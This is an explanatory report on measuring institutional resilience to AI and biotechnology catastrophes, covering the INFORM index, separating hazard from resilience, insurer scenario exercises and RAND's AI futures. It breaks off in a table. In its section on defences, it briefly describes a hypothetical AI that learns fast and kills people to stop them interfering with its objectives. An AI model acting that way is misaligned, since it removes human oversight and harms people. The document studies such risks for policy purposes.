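# Indicators of Institutional Resilience to Catastrophic Technological Risk

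## What does it mean for institutions to be resilient to a technological catastrophe?

Institutional resilience is the ability of governing bodies to keep working through a shock and to limit the harm it does to society. These bodies include ministries, regulators, public health agencies, emergency services and international organisations. The shocks considered here are catastrophes caused by artificial intelligence (AI) or biotechnology, either of which could in principle produce a disaster larger than any that modern governments have handled. Researchers cannot measure resilience directly or wait for such a disaster to test it, so they look for indicators, which are observable signs of resilience such as a law, a stockpile or the result of an exercise.

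Researchers in this field borrow most of their vocabulary from ecology and the study of natural disasters, and they do not always mean the same thing by the same word.

### Catastrophic risk and its parts

In *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, a briefing for the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) and the International Science Council, Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023) describe global catastrophic risks as events that could cause widespread disaster beyond the combined power of governments and companies to control. They set the threshold at the loss of at least 10 per cent of the world's population, or a change in humanity's future course, with recovery still possible. By their figures, COVID-19 killed between 6 and 20 million people, about 0.1 per cent of the population, so an event that killed 10 per cent would be roughly a hundred times deadlier. They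 concede that 10 per cent is arbitrary. Some researchers prefer 25 per cent together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food, and critics object that the definition sets no period over which to count the losses. An existential risk is more severe because it could lead to human extinction or the irreversible collapse of society worldwide.

No modern government has a record of handling events that reach this threshold, so all the evidence about how institutions perform comes from smaller events, and anyone who uses it has to argue that it also applies to larger ones. Official hazard catalogues help only a little. Stauffer and colleagues identified ten hazards in a United Nations list of 302 that could escalate globally, including deadly pandemics and infrastructure disruption. The list did not include AI, which they treat as a process that can create or amplify other hazards.

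Disaster researchers divide risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. A hazard is an event or activity that could cause harm, described by its likelihood and strength regardless of society's defences. Exposure means the people, systems and assets that the hazard would reach. Vulnerability means the background conditions that make a society more easily harmed by it. *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2024) writes existential risk as the product of these three and distinguishes hazard from vulnerability: "a hazard is what kills us, and a vulnerability is how we die". An earthquake is a hazard, a town in the earthquake zone is exposed, and weak buildings make the town vulnerable.

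The remaining part, capacity, comes in two forms. Coping capacity consists of the resources and systems that let a society respond to a shock and recover soon after. Adaptive capacity is the ability to plan for future shocks, learn from past ones and change institutions accordingly.

In an AI-assisted cyberattack on a national electricity grid, the hazard is the attack, including its likelihood and the damage the malicious code can do. Exposure covers the power stations and everything they power, from hospitals to water pumps. If the grid is centralised and uses the same components throughout, that uniformity is a vulnerability, because one flaw can give an attacker access to all of it. (Computer security specialists use "vulnerability" more narrowly, for a flaw that an attacker can exploit.) Coping capacity comes from engineers who can cut off infected networks and run essential services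 on backup systems. Adaptive capacity comes from a regulator that studies the attack and changes the security rules.

Another example is the release of an engineered virus, by accident or on purpose. The hazard is the release, together with how easily the virus spreads and how often it kills. Modern travel exposes nearly everyone. Liu and colleagues give examples of vulnerability that apply here, such as a public that undermines the disaster response because it distrusts the authorities. Contact tracers, hospital beds and vaccine stocks provide coping capacity. A government shows adaptive capacity if it tightens laboratory rules after an earlier, harmless leak.

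Institutions can appear in more than one place in this scheme. Liu and colleagues define a category of institutional vulnerability, which includes missing crisis-management bodies and bureaucratic incentives that block coordination. An assessment that records a competent emergency agency as a capacity and the absence of one as a vulnerability counts the same fact twice.

### From ecology to disaster policy

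Alexander (2013), in *Resilience and disaster risk reduction*, traces the word "resilience" from the Latin *resilire*, to leap back, to nineteenth-century engineering, where William Rankine applied it to steel beams in 1858. A resilient beam resists a load through its rigidity and absorbs it by deforming. Alexander sees similar qualities in a society under stress, which needs the strength to hold together and the flexibility to adapt.

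C. S. Holling's *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (1973) gave resilience its best-known scientific meaning by distinguishing it from stability, which ecologists had conflated with it. Stability is the ability to return to an equilibrium after a temporary disturbance, and a system is more stable the faster it returns and the less it fluctuates. Resilience is the ability to absorb change and still keep the same relationships among the system's parts. The spruce budworm, an insect of eastern Canada's forests, shows that a system can be resilient without being stable. The budworm stays rare for long periods, but after a run of dry years in mature forest it multiplies and destroys most of the mature balsam fir. The outbreak spares much of the spruce and birch, which the fir would otherwise crowd out, and young fir grows back, so the wide swings in budworm numbers sustain the whole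 community.

Fishing fleets on the Great Lakes took large catches of sturgeon, herring and whitefish for years until the populations suddenly collapsed, and the fish did not return to their former numbers when fishing eased. Holling warned that managing for a constant yield may make a system steadier but less resilient. His warning also applies to public bodies. A public health laboratory that meets its targets every year with no spare staff looks stable, but its steady output is little evidence of how it would handle a surge in demand.

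Disaster policy adopted the term "resilience" later and with a different emphasis. In 2005 the Hyogo Framework, a United Nations plan for reducing disaster losses, called on governments to invest in resilience (GSDRC, *Disaster resilience on the international agenda*). The United Nations' *Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction 2015–2030* defined resilience as the ability of a community or other system exposed to a hazard to withstand, absorb and live with the effects, and to recover promptly and efficiently with its essential structures and functions preserved or restored. UNDRR's 2017 definition, reproduced in PreventionWeb's *Resilience*, adds the abilities to adapt and to transform.

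Alexander had already pointed out that the earlier definition mixes aims that can conflict, since a society may restore its old equilibrium or leave it for a new one. For example, an indicator of recovery time would score a government that reinstates its old inspection system within a week of a laboratory accident above one that spends a year replacing it, even though the second may be safer in the end.

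The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research that more than 100 experts helped produce, is the fullest official treatment of resilience for AI. It sorts resilience measures by function. Resistance measures, taken before a shock, make it less likely or less severe. Absorption measures keep critical functions running during the shock, and recovery measures restore normal function afterwards. Adaptation measures change systems so that the next shock does less damage. A single measure may serve several functions. The report's examples for attacks that use AI include the following:

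| Function | Biological attack | Cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| Resist | Screening DNA orders for dangerous sequences; checking who the customers are | Multi-factor authentication; regular searches for weaknesses |
| Absorb | Early detection networks, contact tracing, quarantine | Isolating infected systems while backups maintain critical operations |
| Recover | Stockpiles of vaccines, antibiotics and equipment | Restoring systems from offline backups |
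| Adapt | Stronger international governance of biosecurity | Incentives for better security; reporting incidents to qualified bodies |

Including "resist" in the definition of resilience can lead to double counting, and the same report's glossary leaves it out. For example, DNA screening makes an attack less likely, so an analyst who estimates the hazard from how often attacks happen has already included the effect of screening. Crediting a country for screening under resilience would then count that effect twice.

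*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) defines resilience as society's capacity to keep repeating a cycle of identifying and assessing risks, finding possible responses, carrying out the appropriate ones, and measuring whether they work. This definition does not use the four functions. Most of the cycle is adaptive capacity, and a country could be good at it and still have too few hospital beds.

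### Surviving the shock and protecting society

Calling an institution resilient can mean that it survives a catastrophe or that it protects other people from harm. An institution survives if its staff reach their posts, its records remain intact and its decisions still have force. In everyday speech, people use "resilient institutions" in both senses without distinguishing them.

Bengio and colleagues give a small example from Hurricane Sandy, which struck New York in 2012. The airports resumed operations fairly quickly, but flights remained delayed because road and rail disruptions kept airline employees from getting to work. Anyone who looked only at the airports would have recorded a fast recovery.

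An institution usually has to survive a catastrophe to protect the public from it. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, advise against keeping the contingency plan for a power cut on computers, since it could be inaccessible when needed. But an organisation can also protect itself at society's expense. The paper notes that the prospect of blame discourages people from causing risks but also encourages them to hide risks, which weakens both prevention and response. An agency that came through a crisis with its budget and reputation intact may have done so by concealing risks. Continuity plans and backup offices are therefore evidence that an institution can survive, but evidence that it protects the public has to come from what happened to people in a crisis, or what would have happened to them in a realistic test.

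### How catastrophes get past defences

Which institutions need to be resilient depends on how a catastrophe unfolds, and two accounts have been influential enough to compare.

*Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) breaks a catastrophe into a critical system that fails, a mechanism that spreads the failure around the world, and a failure to prevent or mitigate either. The critical systems range from physical processes and the organs of the body to food supply, health care and utilities. The paper treats spread separately because damage to a critical system, such as a regional crop failure, does not necessarily threaten most of humanity. A cyberattack spreads at the speed of digital communication and can shut down health and security systems and disrupt power plants. An engineered virus attacks the body, copies itself and travels through airports.

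Institutions contribute to a catastrophe when they fail to prevent or mitigate it. For an accidental release from a laboratory, Avin and colleagues list failures at three levels: individuals may lack skill or misjudge risks, the institution may have bad incentives or too few staff, and the bodies above it may be weak at monitoring and enforcement. This detail matters for policy because two pandemics that look alike in hospital might need very different remedies if one began with underfunded surveillance of animal diseases and the other with a laboratory leak.

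Cotton-Barratt and colleagues work instead with a sequence of defences. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience stops a global catastrophe from ending in extinction. (Their "resilience" is much narrower than UNDRR's. It concerns whether some people survive and can rebuild, and much of what disaster agencies mean by the word falls under response.) The probability *p* that a given risk causes extinction is then

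*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

where *c* is the probability that the risk gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, *g* the probability that this catastrophe becomes global, and *e* the probability that the global catastrophe leads to extinction.

Suppose, for illustration, that *c* is 0.2, *g* is 0.1 and *e* is 0.05. Then *p* is 0.001, or one in a thousand. Halving any of the three halves *p*, but subtracting 0.04 from *c* lowers *p* by a fifth, while subtracting it from *e* lowers *p* by four fifths. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise planners to find the factor they can halve the most times with a given budget. Because the cheap improvements in any one layer run out, a large budget should normally be split among all three. The exception is when one layer hardly works. If a large asteroid hits the Earth, *g* is close to 1, and money for response would do more good if spent on prevention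 or on securing food for survivors.

On this account, institutions have more chances to stop an engineered pandemic than an AI catastrophe. A pandemic cascades, meaning that it grows through many moderate steps, and institutions can intervene at each one. Because growth is exponential, an early response achieves far more than a late one, although a long incubation period can hide the danger. The AI case that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider is a system that unexpectedly learns very fast and kills people to prevent them from interfering with its objectives. They classify this case as scaling by leverage, meaning that it grows in one or a few large jumps and leaves few chances to respond. Such a system might also anticipate the survivors' plans. Excellent outbreak control would therefore make a country much more resilient to the pandemic, but perhaps only slightly more resilient to the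 AI system.

Poor governance can weaken every layer. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call such conditions risk factors, and give the example of regional wars that hinder cooperation without ever becoming global. If bad government doubled *c*, *g* and *e* together, *p* would rise eightfold, which is a good reason to look at general state capacity as well as specialised agencies. The formula leaves out interactions between layers. For example, traffic restrictions can slow both a pandemic and research on a treatment. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also do not address whether governments would carry out the policies they recommend. Avin and colleagues are more useful on that question because their classification includes failures of institutions and incentives.

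### When recovery counts for nothing

Ordinary disaster policies, such as compensation, reconstruction and "building back better", assume there will be time to recover afterwards. Avin and colleagues judge these tools inadequate for threats that leave little time to react and no second chance, and Stauffer and colleagues list irreversible shifts in society among the features that escalating hazards share. Holling gives a modest example from nature, a small crater lake in Italy whose long record of absorbing change did not reveal its limit. The lake kept much the same character for well over a thousand years while the land around it changed from steppe to grassland to forest. Then, around 171 BC, the Romans built a road that subtly altered the flow of water, and the whole lake changed abruptly to another condition.

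The most useful indicators of resilience change with the severity of the catastrophe. For a cyberattack that blacks out a region for three days, the time needed to restore power is one of the best indicators. In a pandemic that kills millions, recovery still matters, but the speed of detection and the ability to slow transmission matter more. When the loss is beyond repair, recovery time has no value as an indicator, and the useful indicators are those of prevention, such as monitoring, enforcement, and whether someone has the authority to stop a dangerous activity. Liu and colleagues accept that for a few hazards, such as a physics experiment that made this part of space uninhabitable, vulnerability and exposure hardly matter and only controlling the hazard would help.

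Adaptive capacity also changes, because institutions commonly learn from disasters but cannot learn from one that destroys them all. They have to learn instead from exercises and near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not. Some evidence suggests that governments are bad at this. For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy and found widespread doubt that existing governance was adequate. Several thought that better systems would come only after a disaster of some size. A United Nations health security official told them in early 2020 that "if a crisis hits tomorrow, it's too late". The sample was small and drawn from the researchers' own contacts, so it cannot show how common these views are, but the interviewees had direct knowledge of the institutions they doubted.

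### Structural and performance indicators

An indicator is only as good as the causal explanation linking it to the quality it is meant to measure. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi et al., 2025) therefore begins by defining the outcome of interest and the capacities that might produce it but cannot be observed directly.

A structural indicator records whether an arrangement exists, such as a law that requires DNA suppliers to screen orders, an agency with a mandate for cyber emergencies, or a written pandemic plan. A performance indicator records how well an arrangement worked in use or in a test. Examples include the share of dangerous test orders that suppliers caught and the hours that operators needed to restore a grid from backups.

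Structural indicators are easy to collect and compare across countries, and they are available before any disaster. Their weakness is that an arrangement can exist and still fail. Before the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, Japan had authorities that supervised its nuclear industry, and a checklist would have recorded them. Avin and colleagues point out that the same authorities were also supposed to promote nuclear technology, and that people moved between the industry and its regulator. A more detailed structural indicator, such as whether the regulator was independent, might have revealed the problem.

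Performance indicators come closer to measuring resilience itself, but they are harder to get and easy to misread. A country that contains a mild outbreak in two weeks has not necessarily done better than one that takes two months to contain a severe outbreak, because the result depends on the hazard as well as the institutions. One remedy is for assessors to test every institution against a common scenario, with the same specified shock, so that differences in results reflect the institutions.

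Many existing indicators of resilience focus on background conditions. PreventionWeb's list of what such indicators have typically covered includes education, economic prospects, infrastructure and political structures, and few items on it describe how anything worked under stress. Surveys of confidence are weaker evidence still, because they record what people believe about the arrangements, which may differ from how the arrangements would perform. In one World Economic Forum survey, reproduced by Bengio and colleagues, 409 respondents from 57 countries rated preparedness for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Evidence is scarcer for AI than for most hazards. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence that most resilience measures work in an AI context, so even a complete list of the measures in place would leave their effect largely unknown.

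### Who carries the burden

Some people object to talk of resilience on the grounds that it makes a technology's arrival seem inevitable and shifts responsibility to those downstream, who are then pressed to "adjust". Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) describe this objection in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*. They add that technology companies have used the word to promote their philanthropy and to argue against regulation, and they warn that it could become an empty buzzword. To guard against this, they insist that resilience is always resilience *to* a particular threat.

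Bengio and colleagues reply, in effect, that resilience adds a layer of defence without replacing the others. Technical safeguards may fail after release, and some harms arise from how AI systems interact with each other and with institutions, which no single developer can control. A society that relied on developers alone would have no other defence when their safeguards failed.

The reply is logically sound, but it does not settle who pays. Bengio and colleagues note that developers bear only part of the potential cost of the risks they create, and that individual organisations tend to underinvest in resilience because its benefits are so widely spread. Apart from a $25 billion pledge by the OpenAI Foundation, which also covers other causes, the commitments they list are modest, such as a $2 million fund from Microsoft and OpenAI and up to £4 million in grants from the UK AI Security Institute.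 By comparison, private investment in generative AI came to $33.9 billion in 2024. If a developer cited a country's high resilience score as grounds for dropping a safeguard, the objection would hold in that case, however carefully the assessors had defined their terms.

Simons and colleagues propose applying the assessment to the companies instead. In a trial using Microsoft's public documents, they looked at how the company's decisions about deploying AI agents (systems that plan and act on a user's behalf) affected other people's ability to withstand failures. Under their scheme, wide deployment can make society more vulnerable, and monitoring tools that let customers detect a failure in time count towards society's coping capacity.

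## How can resilience be assessed separately from hazard?

A country may suffer little harm from a technology because the danger is small or because its institutions contain the danger well. If the danger has been small so far, the institutions are untested, and a more capable AI model or a cheaper way to make viruses could overwhelm them. If the institutions have contained the danger, the government should keep funding them. A single score for overall risk does not distinguish between these two explanations.

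Assessing resilience and hazard separately also helps keep assessors' views of one from biasing their views of the other. Two experts can agree on every fact about an emergency agency and still score it differently because they disagree about AI. An expert who believes that advanced AI is close to causing a catastrophe may find almost any agency inadequate, while one who thinks the danger is exaggerated may find the same agency good. Views about resilience can also bias views about the hazard, as when officials who are proud of their agency play down the threat it faces.

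For AI, there is a more practical reason to assess resilience separately from hazard. Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026) point out in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* that conventional risk assessment relies on estimates of an event's likelihood and severity, which are hard to make with confidence for many AI risks. For example, analysts may know that AI systems can help with certain cyber tasks but not how much more often attacks will occur across an economy. The article presents a guide, supported by the Montreal AI institute Mila, that advises governments to reduce vulnerabilities, limit the spread of harm and preserve their ability to adapt. A government can do all this before anyone agrees on a probability, provided that someone can assess its vulnerabilities and capacities separately from the hazard.

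### The INFORM Risk Index

INFORM, the Index for Risk Management, is the best-known attempt to keep the parts of risk separate. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre develops it with United Nations agencies, donors and other partners, who use it to identify countries where a disaster could overwhelm the national response. The index scores 191 countries from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning greater risk.

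According to the Joint Research Centre's *INFORM Risk Methodology*, the index has three dimensions: hazard and exposure, vulnerability, and lack of coping capacity. Hazard and exposure form one dimension because a hazard that reaches nobody poses no risk. The overall score is the cube root of the product of the three:

Risk = (hazard and exposure × vulnerability × lack of coping capacity)^(1/3)

If any of the three is zero, so is the risk. The following two invented countries get the same result:

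| Country | Hazard and exposure | Vulnerability | Lack of coping capacity | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 2 | 3.2 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3.2 |

In both cases the product is 32, and its cube root, the risk score, is about 3.2. But B is much weaker, with scores for vulnerability and lack of coping capacity twice as high as A's. Its risk score matches A's only because it faces lower hazards. If B faced A's hazards, its risk score would rise to 5.0.

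Changes in the overall risk score over time are just as ambiguous. A's score would fall to 2.5 if its hazard score fell from 8 to 4, or if its score for lack of coping capacity fell from 2 to 1. Anyone who saw only the overall score could not tell whether A had been lucky or had spent ten years building an emergency service.

The Joint Research Centre publishes the three dimension scores alongside the overall one, but people tend to quote only the overall score. BusinessWorld's *Philippines lands 46th in crisis preparedness rankings* (2026) reported that the Philippines had a risk score of 5.3 and ranked 46th. The text described the index correctly, but the headline called a ranking of risk a ranking of preparedness. INFORM ranks the countries at greatest risk first, so 46th place means that 45 countries had higher risk scores. The score doesn't show whether the Philippines is well or badly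 prepared, because it also reflects the country's typhoons and earthquakes. Someone who read only the headline might conclude that the Philippines was better prepared than three quarters of the world.

INFORM places factors that depend on the type of hazard in its hazard and exposure dimension, and all other factors in its vulnerability and lack of coping capacity dimensions. The strength of buildings, for example, counts under hazard and exposure, because a building that survives a flood may collapse in an earthquake. Vulnerability covers conditions such as poverty, inequality and the number of displaced people, while lack of coping capacity covers institutions and infrastructure. *Index for Risk Management INFORM Concept and Methodology Report* (Marin-Ferrer, Vernaccini and Poljansek, 2017) based half of the institutional score on governments' own reports of their progress under the Hyogo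 Framework. Because governments may overstate their progress, the other half came from outside measures of government effectiveness and corruption.

INFORM's method is useful here, although the index does not measure the risk of an AI catastrophe. Marin-Ferrer and colleagues left out technological hazards because they lacked the data. Besides a list of nuclear and chemical plants, they needed to know how likely each plant was to fail and how far the damage would spread, including across borders. By 2024 the developers had added natural epidemics, such as Ebola and dengue, but armed conflict was the only human-made hazard in the index.

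The Commission's *JRC Statistical Audit of the INFORM Risk index* (Lagüera González and Smallenbroek, 2024) shows how separate the dimensions are in practice. It reports correlations, which run from −1 (a perfect negative linear relationship) through 0 (none) to 1 (a perfect positive one). The hazard and exposure dimension had a correlation of 0.59 with vulnerability and 0.48 with lack of coping capacity, so countries in more danger also tended to be more vulnerable and less able to cope.

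Almost all of this overlap comes from conflict:

| | Vulnerability | Lack of coping capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Natural hazards | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Human hazards (conflict) | 0.64 | 0.53 |

This is probably because bad government can help cause a war, and war destroys institutions, whereas no government causes earthquakes. The hazard measure also included facts about institutions, since the conflict forecast that Marin-Ferrer and colleagues used as a hazard indicator draws on a country's type of regime and its social and economic conditions. Catastrophes from AI and biotechnology would also be human-made, so an assessor should expect resilience and hazard to be as hard to separate for them as for conflict.

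Epidemics are a borderline case. Exposure to them correlated at 0.78 with weak infrastructure but only 0.38 with natural hazards, its current category. Lagüera González and Smallenbroek mention moving it to socio-economic vulnerability as one option. That would make the index more coherent statistically, but would put a hazard among the background conditions that are supposed to be independent of hazards. For anyone trying to keep hazards and background conditions separate, the reason for classifying a variable as one or the other matters more than its correlations.

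### How hazard leaks into a resilience score

Even careful assessors can let information about the danger affect a score meant to describe institutions. This happens in at least four ways.

The most common mistake is to treat losses as proof of weakness when the shocks differed in size. Suppose malware infects 1,000 hospital computers in one country and causes $20 million of damage, while in another it infects 10,000 and causes $100 million. The second country lost five times as much, but it also faced an attack ten times as large. Low losses can mislead in the same way. PreventionWeb's *Lower losses, growing risks* (2026) put global losses from natural disasters in the first half of 2026 slightly below the ten-year average, but one half-year of lower losses does not show that defences had improved.

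Marin-Ferrer and colleagues deliberately include some information about hazard in INFORM by counting people affected by recent natural disasters as part of a country's vulnerability. The latest year has full weight, the year before it half and the year before that a quarter. They reason that people who are still recovering are easier to harm, which makes sense for an aid agency deciding where to send help. But this distorts comparisons between institutions, because a country that has just had a large earthquake will score worse than an equally well-run neighbour that has not. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* has the same problem where it suggests the number and severity of cyberattacks as an indicator of vulnerability.

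Another error, as with DNA screening, is to count a preventive measure twice. Suppose a country's laboratories have two accidental releases per decade, each costing $100 million, until new inspections halve the number. Expected losses fall from $200 million per decade to $100 million. If an analyst uses the lower rate as the hazard and also halves the estimated cost of each release to credit the inspections, the result is $50 million, half the correct figure. The definition of resilience that Simons and colleagues use makes this mistake easy, because it includes adapting to reduce the risk of shocks occurring in the first place. Marin-Ferrer and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in INFORM. Disaster-reduction measures that count as coping capacity may also reduce exposure, and their method cannot represent this interaction.

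Governments also tend to write rules because the danger has grown. Suppose a country with 50 laboratories handling dangerous viruses passes an inspection law after a near miss, while a neighbour with two such laboratories sees no need for one. The first country would score higher for resilience on a checklist of laws, although its law is partly a sign of greater hazard. An analyst who compared laws with accidents across many countries might wrongly conclude that inspection laws cause accidents.

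Recent American policy follows this pattern. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) note in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in 2002, after the attacks of September 11, 2001. In April 2026 the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve met leading banks to discuss the threats from Claude Mythos, a new model from the AI company Anthropic. After Mythos was announced, leading AI firms tightened the restrictions on their own models, and some officials who had favoured light regulation began to consider requiring approval before release. A structural indicator of AI safeguards would have improved during those months. The new safeguards may well have been useful, but the danger had also grown, and the indicator could not show whether the safeguards had grown more than the danger.

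Finally, some inputs increase both hazard and resilience. An AI model that finds flaws in software helps defenders to repair them and attackers to exploit them. A large biotechnology sector has more laboratories that could leak and more people who could misuse their skills, but it can also develop and manufacture vaccines faster. Anyone who includes the size of the sector in a resilience index has to decide whether larger is better or worse, and either choice is partly wrong. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* lists chemical and biological expertise under vulnerability and the availability of specialists under coping capacity, so the same people can count towards both.

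### Keeping the two apart

Assessors can prevent much of this if they begin with a written rule that assigns each variable to one side. INFORM's rule, which asks whether a factor depends on the hazard, is awkward for technological catastrophes because many of the best defences work against only one hazard. A stock of smallpox vaccine is useless in a blackout, but it is plainly a coping capacity. A better test is to ask what a change in the variable would do. If it would alter the chance or strength of the shock, the variable belongs on the hazard side. If it would alter the harm from a shock of given strength, it belongs on the resilience side, together with vulnerability and coping capacity. Some illustrative assignments follow:

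| Variable | Side | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Screening of DNA orders | Hazard | Makes an attack less likely |
| Number of laboratories handling dangerous viruses | Hazard | Each one could have an accident |
| Spare capacity to manufacture vaccines | Resilience | Reduces deaths after a release |
| Public access to AI models that find software flaws | Hazard | Gives attackers more opportunities |
| Time that defenders using AI need to detect an intrusion | Resilience | Limits the damage from a given attack |

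The table splits inputs that affect both hazard and resilience into narrower variables. It has no single entry for "biotechnology" or "AI", because some features of each increase the danger and others strengthen the defence. The rule also needs a defined starting point for the shock, because a firewall that stops a cyberattack is part of resilience if the shock is the attempted attack, but is prevention and belongs with the hazard if the shock is a successful intrusion.

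One drawback is that the resilience score gives a ministry no credit for excellent prevention. The remedy is to report prevention openly in the hazard estimate, where it counts once. This matters most for catastrophes that leave no chance of recovery.

The next step is to give hazard and resilience to separate assessors, who see each other's results only after finalising their own. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose a similar division of labour for AI risk. An agency writes a detailed catastrophe scenario, and insurance underwriters, working independently, estimate its probability within a given period and the losses it would cause. The agency combines the estimates, publishes them with the scenario and repeats the process with a new one. Their proposal separates scenario writing from estimation, not hazard from resilience, but the same precaution makes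 sense here because someone who has spent weeks developing a disaster scenario is badly placed to judge how well a ministry would handle it.

The mathematics behind the proposal also keeps the danger and the damage apart. In the simplest version, the number of catastrophes up to time *t* is *N*(*t*), and each causes a loss *Z*. Total losses are then

*X*(*t*) = *Z*₁ + *Z*₂ + … + *Z*_N(t)

If catastrophes occur at an average rate of λ per year and the average loss is *m*, the expected loss per year is λ × *m*. A catastrophe that happens once a century and costs $100 billion has an expected cost of $1 billion per year, as does one that happens once a decade and costs $10 billion. The $1 billion figure alone doesn't show how often catastrophes happen or how much each one costs, and a single INFORM score omits the same information.

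Disaster analysts already estimate impact before they apply probabilities. In *Impact and risk*, which documents a risk tool from the Global Facility for Disaster Reduction and Recovery (GFDRR), the analyst calculates the impact of each hazard scenario, multiplies it by a probability and adds up the results to get the expected annual impact. Another analyst could therefore keep the impact estimates and change the probabilities.

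Assessors then need a common scenario, and bank stress tests are the most familiar model. A financial supervisor invents a severe recession with stated paths for unemployment, house prices and interest rates, applies it to every large bank and calculates how much capital each would have left. Differences in the results come from the banks' own loans, investments and reserves. The supervisor does not have to predict the recession or say how likely it is. An equivalent for biological risk might specify a virus, its rate of spread and its first 100 cases, and then ask each health ministry how it would respond. (Paper answers are weaker evidence than a live exercise.)

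When the only evidence comes from real events that differed in size, assessors should measure loss per unit of shock. In the malware example, the country with 1,000 infected computers lost $20,000 per computer, and the country with 10,000 lost $10,000 per computer. The second country handled the attack better by this measure, although its total damage was greater.

Dividing losses by the size of the shock gives only a crude measure of resilience. Losses may not rise in proportion to the shock. For example, a hospital with 100 free beds may treat 80 patients well but fail badly with 200. Comparisons are safest between shocks of similar size. The measure of shock size also has to reflect the shock as it was before institutions acted on it. Deaths per infected person would be a poor measure for a pandemic, because a government would get no credit for preventing infections. Deaths per imported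 case would be better, although chance and the timing of the cases would still affect it.

The final step is to report the two results side by side. An assessment might put the chance of a major attack on the power grid in the next ten years at between 2 and 20 per cent, and state separately that such an attack would cut off power to a third of the population for about four days. Readers who reject the probability can still use the damage estimate. A minister dividing a budget may eventually need to combine the two, but can do so openly and try several probabilities.

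### Asking insurers to cost an AI catastrophe

Carpenter and colleagues want to create a common-scenario exercise for AI like the one the United States runs for terrorism. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, the federal government shares the cost of extreme attacks with private insurers. Since 2016 the Treasury has also made an annual "data call", in which it publishes a hypothetical attack scenario and asks insurers to estimate the cost. Participation has been mandatory since 2017 for all but small insurers, and at least 90 per cent of the relevant companies respond.

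The scenarios are very specific. One specifies the street corner in Atlanta where a car bomb explodes on a Tuesday morning, the weight of the explosive, the amount of radioactive caesium and the wind direction. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists explode a hijacked cargo plane full of fuel over several data centres in Virginia and launch a cyberattack on a large cloud provider at about the same time. Insurers divide their estimated losses into six categories and work out how much they and the government would each pay. Total losses exceeded $240 billion in one modelled attack on nuclear power plants.

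Carpenter and colleagues propose a similar exercise for severe AI scenarios, arguing that it would produce useful data before any disaster. They also argue that insurers have the statisticians, the computing capacity and the habit of estimating losses with money at stake, which ordinary war games lack. The terrorism programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year. They respond to the charge of alarmism by arguing that underwriting would discipline speculation and give less weight to the least plausible catastrophes.

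That last claim goes further than the exercise they describe. The data call covers the loss if the attack happens but not the probability of the attack, so an absurd scenario could produce a large and careful estimate. The fuller procedure in *Dark Speculation* does include a probability from underwriters, and the claim holds only if a programme for AI includes that step. For assessing resilience, however, omitting the probability is an advantage, because the damage estimate does not depend on anyone's view of how likely the attack is.

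The existing data call is also limited as a measure of resilience because its 2026 scenario assumes that the cloud provider restores service within a week, or 168 hours. This makes the insurers' estimates comparable, but it fixes the recovery time in advance, which is one of the things an assessor of institutions would most like to know. The results therefore describe insurers' financial exposure better than anyone's ability to recover. To test coping capacity, the scenario would have to specify the attack and leave the response open. The Treasury could also ask for estimates with restoration after 48 hours and after 168. The difference would show how much a faster recovery is worth.

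Insurers may not be able to do this for AI. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, finds that insurers lack data on how often AI losses occur and how large they are. It recommends a US federal database of AI incidents and notes that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature. Carpenter and colleagues respond to such doubts by pointing out that many people thought terrorism was uninsurable in autumn 2001. They also expect AI catastrophes to cause familiar kinds of damage, such as deaths, lost business and broken infrastructure, whose costs insurers already know how to estimate.

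Their reply is convincing for a cyberattack on one cloud provider, where AI changes the cause more than the consequences. As Carpenter and colleagues partly concede, it is weaker for a global catastrophe, in which one failure sets off others. The programme also captures only insured losses, so the collapse of a health ministry would hardly appear in it. A data call for AI would provide good evidence about damage from moderately severe events but poor evidence about events near the threshold of a global catastrophe.

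### The same resilience in four AI futures

Analysts can also reverse the common-scenario method by giving institutions a fixed advantage and varying the danger. This shows how much resilience helps.

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for RAND (Jackson, 2026), comes close to assessing resilience separately from hazard. It describes four futures in which advanced AI brings large benefits but accidents, misuse and social disruption cause different amounts of harm. In the mildest future, incidents are small and mostly local, and the benefits far exceed the harm. In the second, incidents are larger or more frequent, leaving only a small net benefit. In the third, damage spreads across industries and borders and slightly exceeds the benefits. In the worst, which Jackson compares to a firestorm, the harm is close to catastrophic.

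Jackson then compares the country or company that wins the race to advanced AI with a runner-up that starts later but has costs 5 per cent lower. He plots this comparison only for the two middle futures and without real data. The invented figures below extend it to all four, with yearly benefits of 100 in every case:

| Future | Winner's costs | Winner's net result | Runner-up's net result |
|---|---|---|---|
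| Significant net benefit | 50 | 50 | 52.5 |
| Small net benefit | 95 | 5 | 9.75 |
| Small net cost | 103 | −3 | 2.15 |
| Significant net cost | 200 | −100 | −90 |

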